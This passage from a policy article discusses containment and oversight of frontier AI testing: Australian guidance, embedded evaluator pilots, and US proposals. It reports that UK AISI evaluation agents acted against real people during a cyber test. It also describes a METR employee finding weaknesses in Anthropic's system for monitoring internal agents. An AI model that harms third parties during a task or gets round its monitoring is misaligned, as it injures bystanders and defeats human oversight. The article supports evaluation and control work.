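The Australian guidance focuses on tests where a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced its safeguards. These conditions are in one respect a better trigger for containment than compute, because they are closely connected to the harm the model could do during the test. An auditor can also check them before the test starts.

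Neither document creates a legal duty. Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by an OpenAI incident at a government agency. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting rules.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. It tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs evaluations before resuming most of its work in late September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

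### Evaluators inside the company

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own rules, but the audit could take place many months after a test. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, so they could examine the containment before a test begins. Banks and nuclear plants already have similar inspections.

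*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the two pilots so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests someone testing the model from outside would probably have missed it.

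The second pilot was the METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Working on site made it easier to ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and to request more complete records. But the researchers couldn't question the model or directly access the infrastructure data. The first pilot examined monitoring already in use and the second examined a past incident, so neither shows how much an embedded evaluator could improve a first test.

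The paper recommends continuous assessments, public reports at least every three months, and a route for taking serious concerns to the company's board. Because evaluators might learn trade secrets, it suggests a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. The legal risk to companies is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an embedded evaluator's findings could likewise become evidence against the developer. Developers could avoid this risk by refusing to take part, which is a good argument for making the assessments compulsory.

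### Federal promises and proposals

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These could include rules for a model's first run, but the announced deadlines don't require them.

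Congress has several proposals but has passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The requirement would do little to protect outsiders from tests that take place before the company applies for approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could affect those tests more. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If this liability covered testing, developers would have a financial reason to contain a model well even if they expected it to be weak. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate held for those 18 months,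 models would be completing tasks 32 times as long.

Amodei's plan for legislation would apply earliest. It includes government power to block risky training, as well as risk assessments at the start of training and at the start of internal deployment. A first cyber test usually falls between those two points, so the containment for that test would have to be set in the first assessment, based only on a forecast of the model's capabilities.
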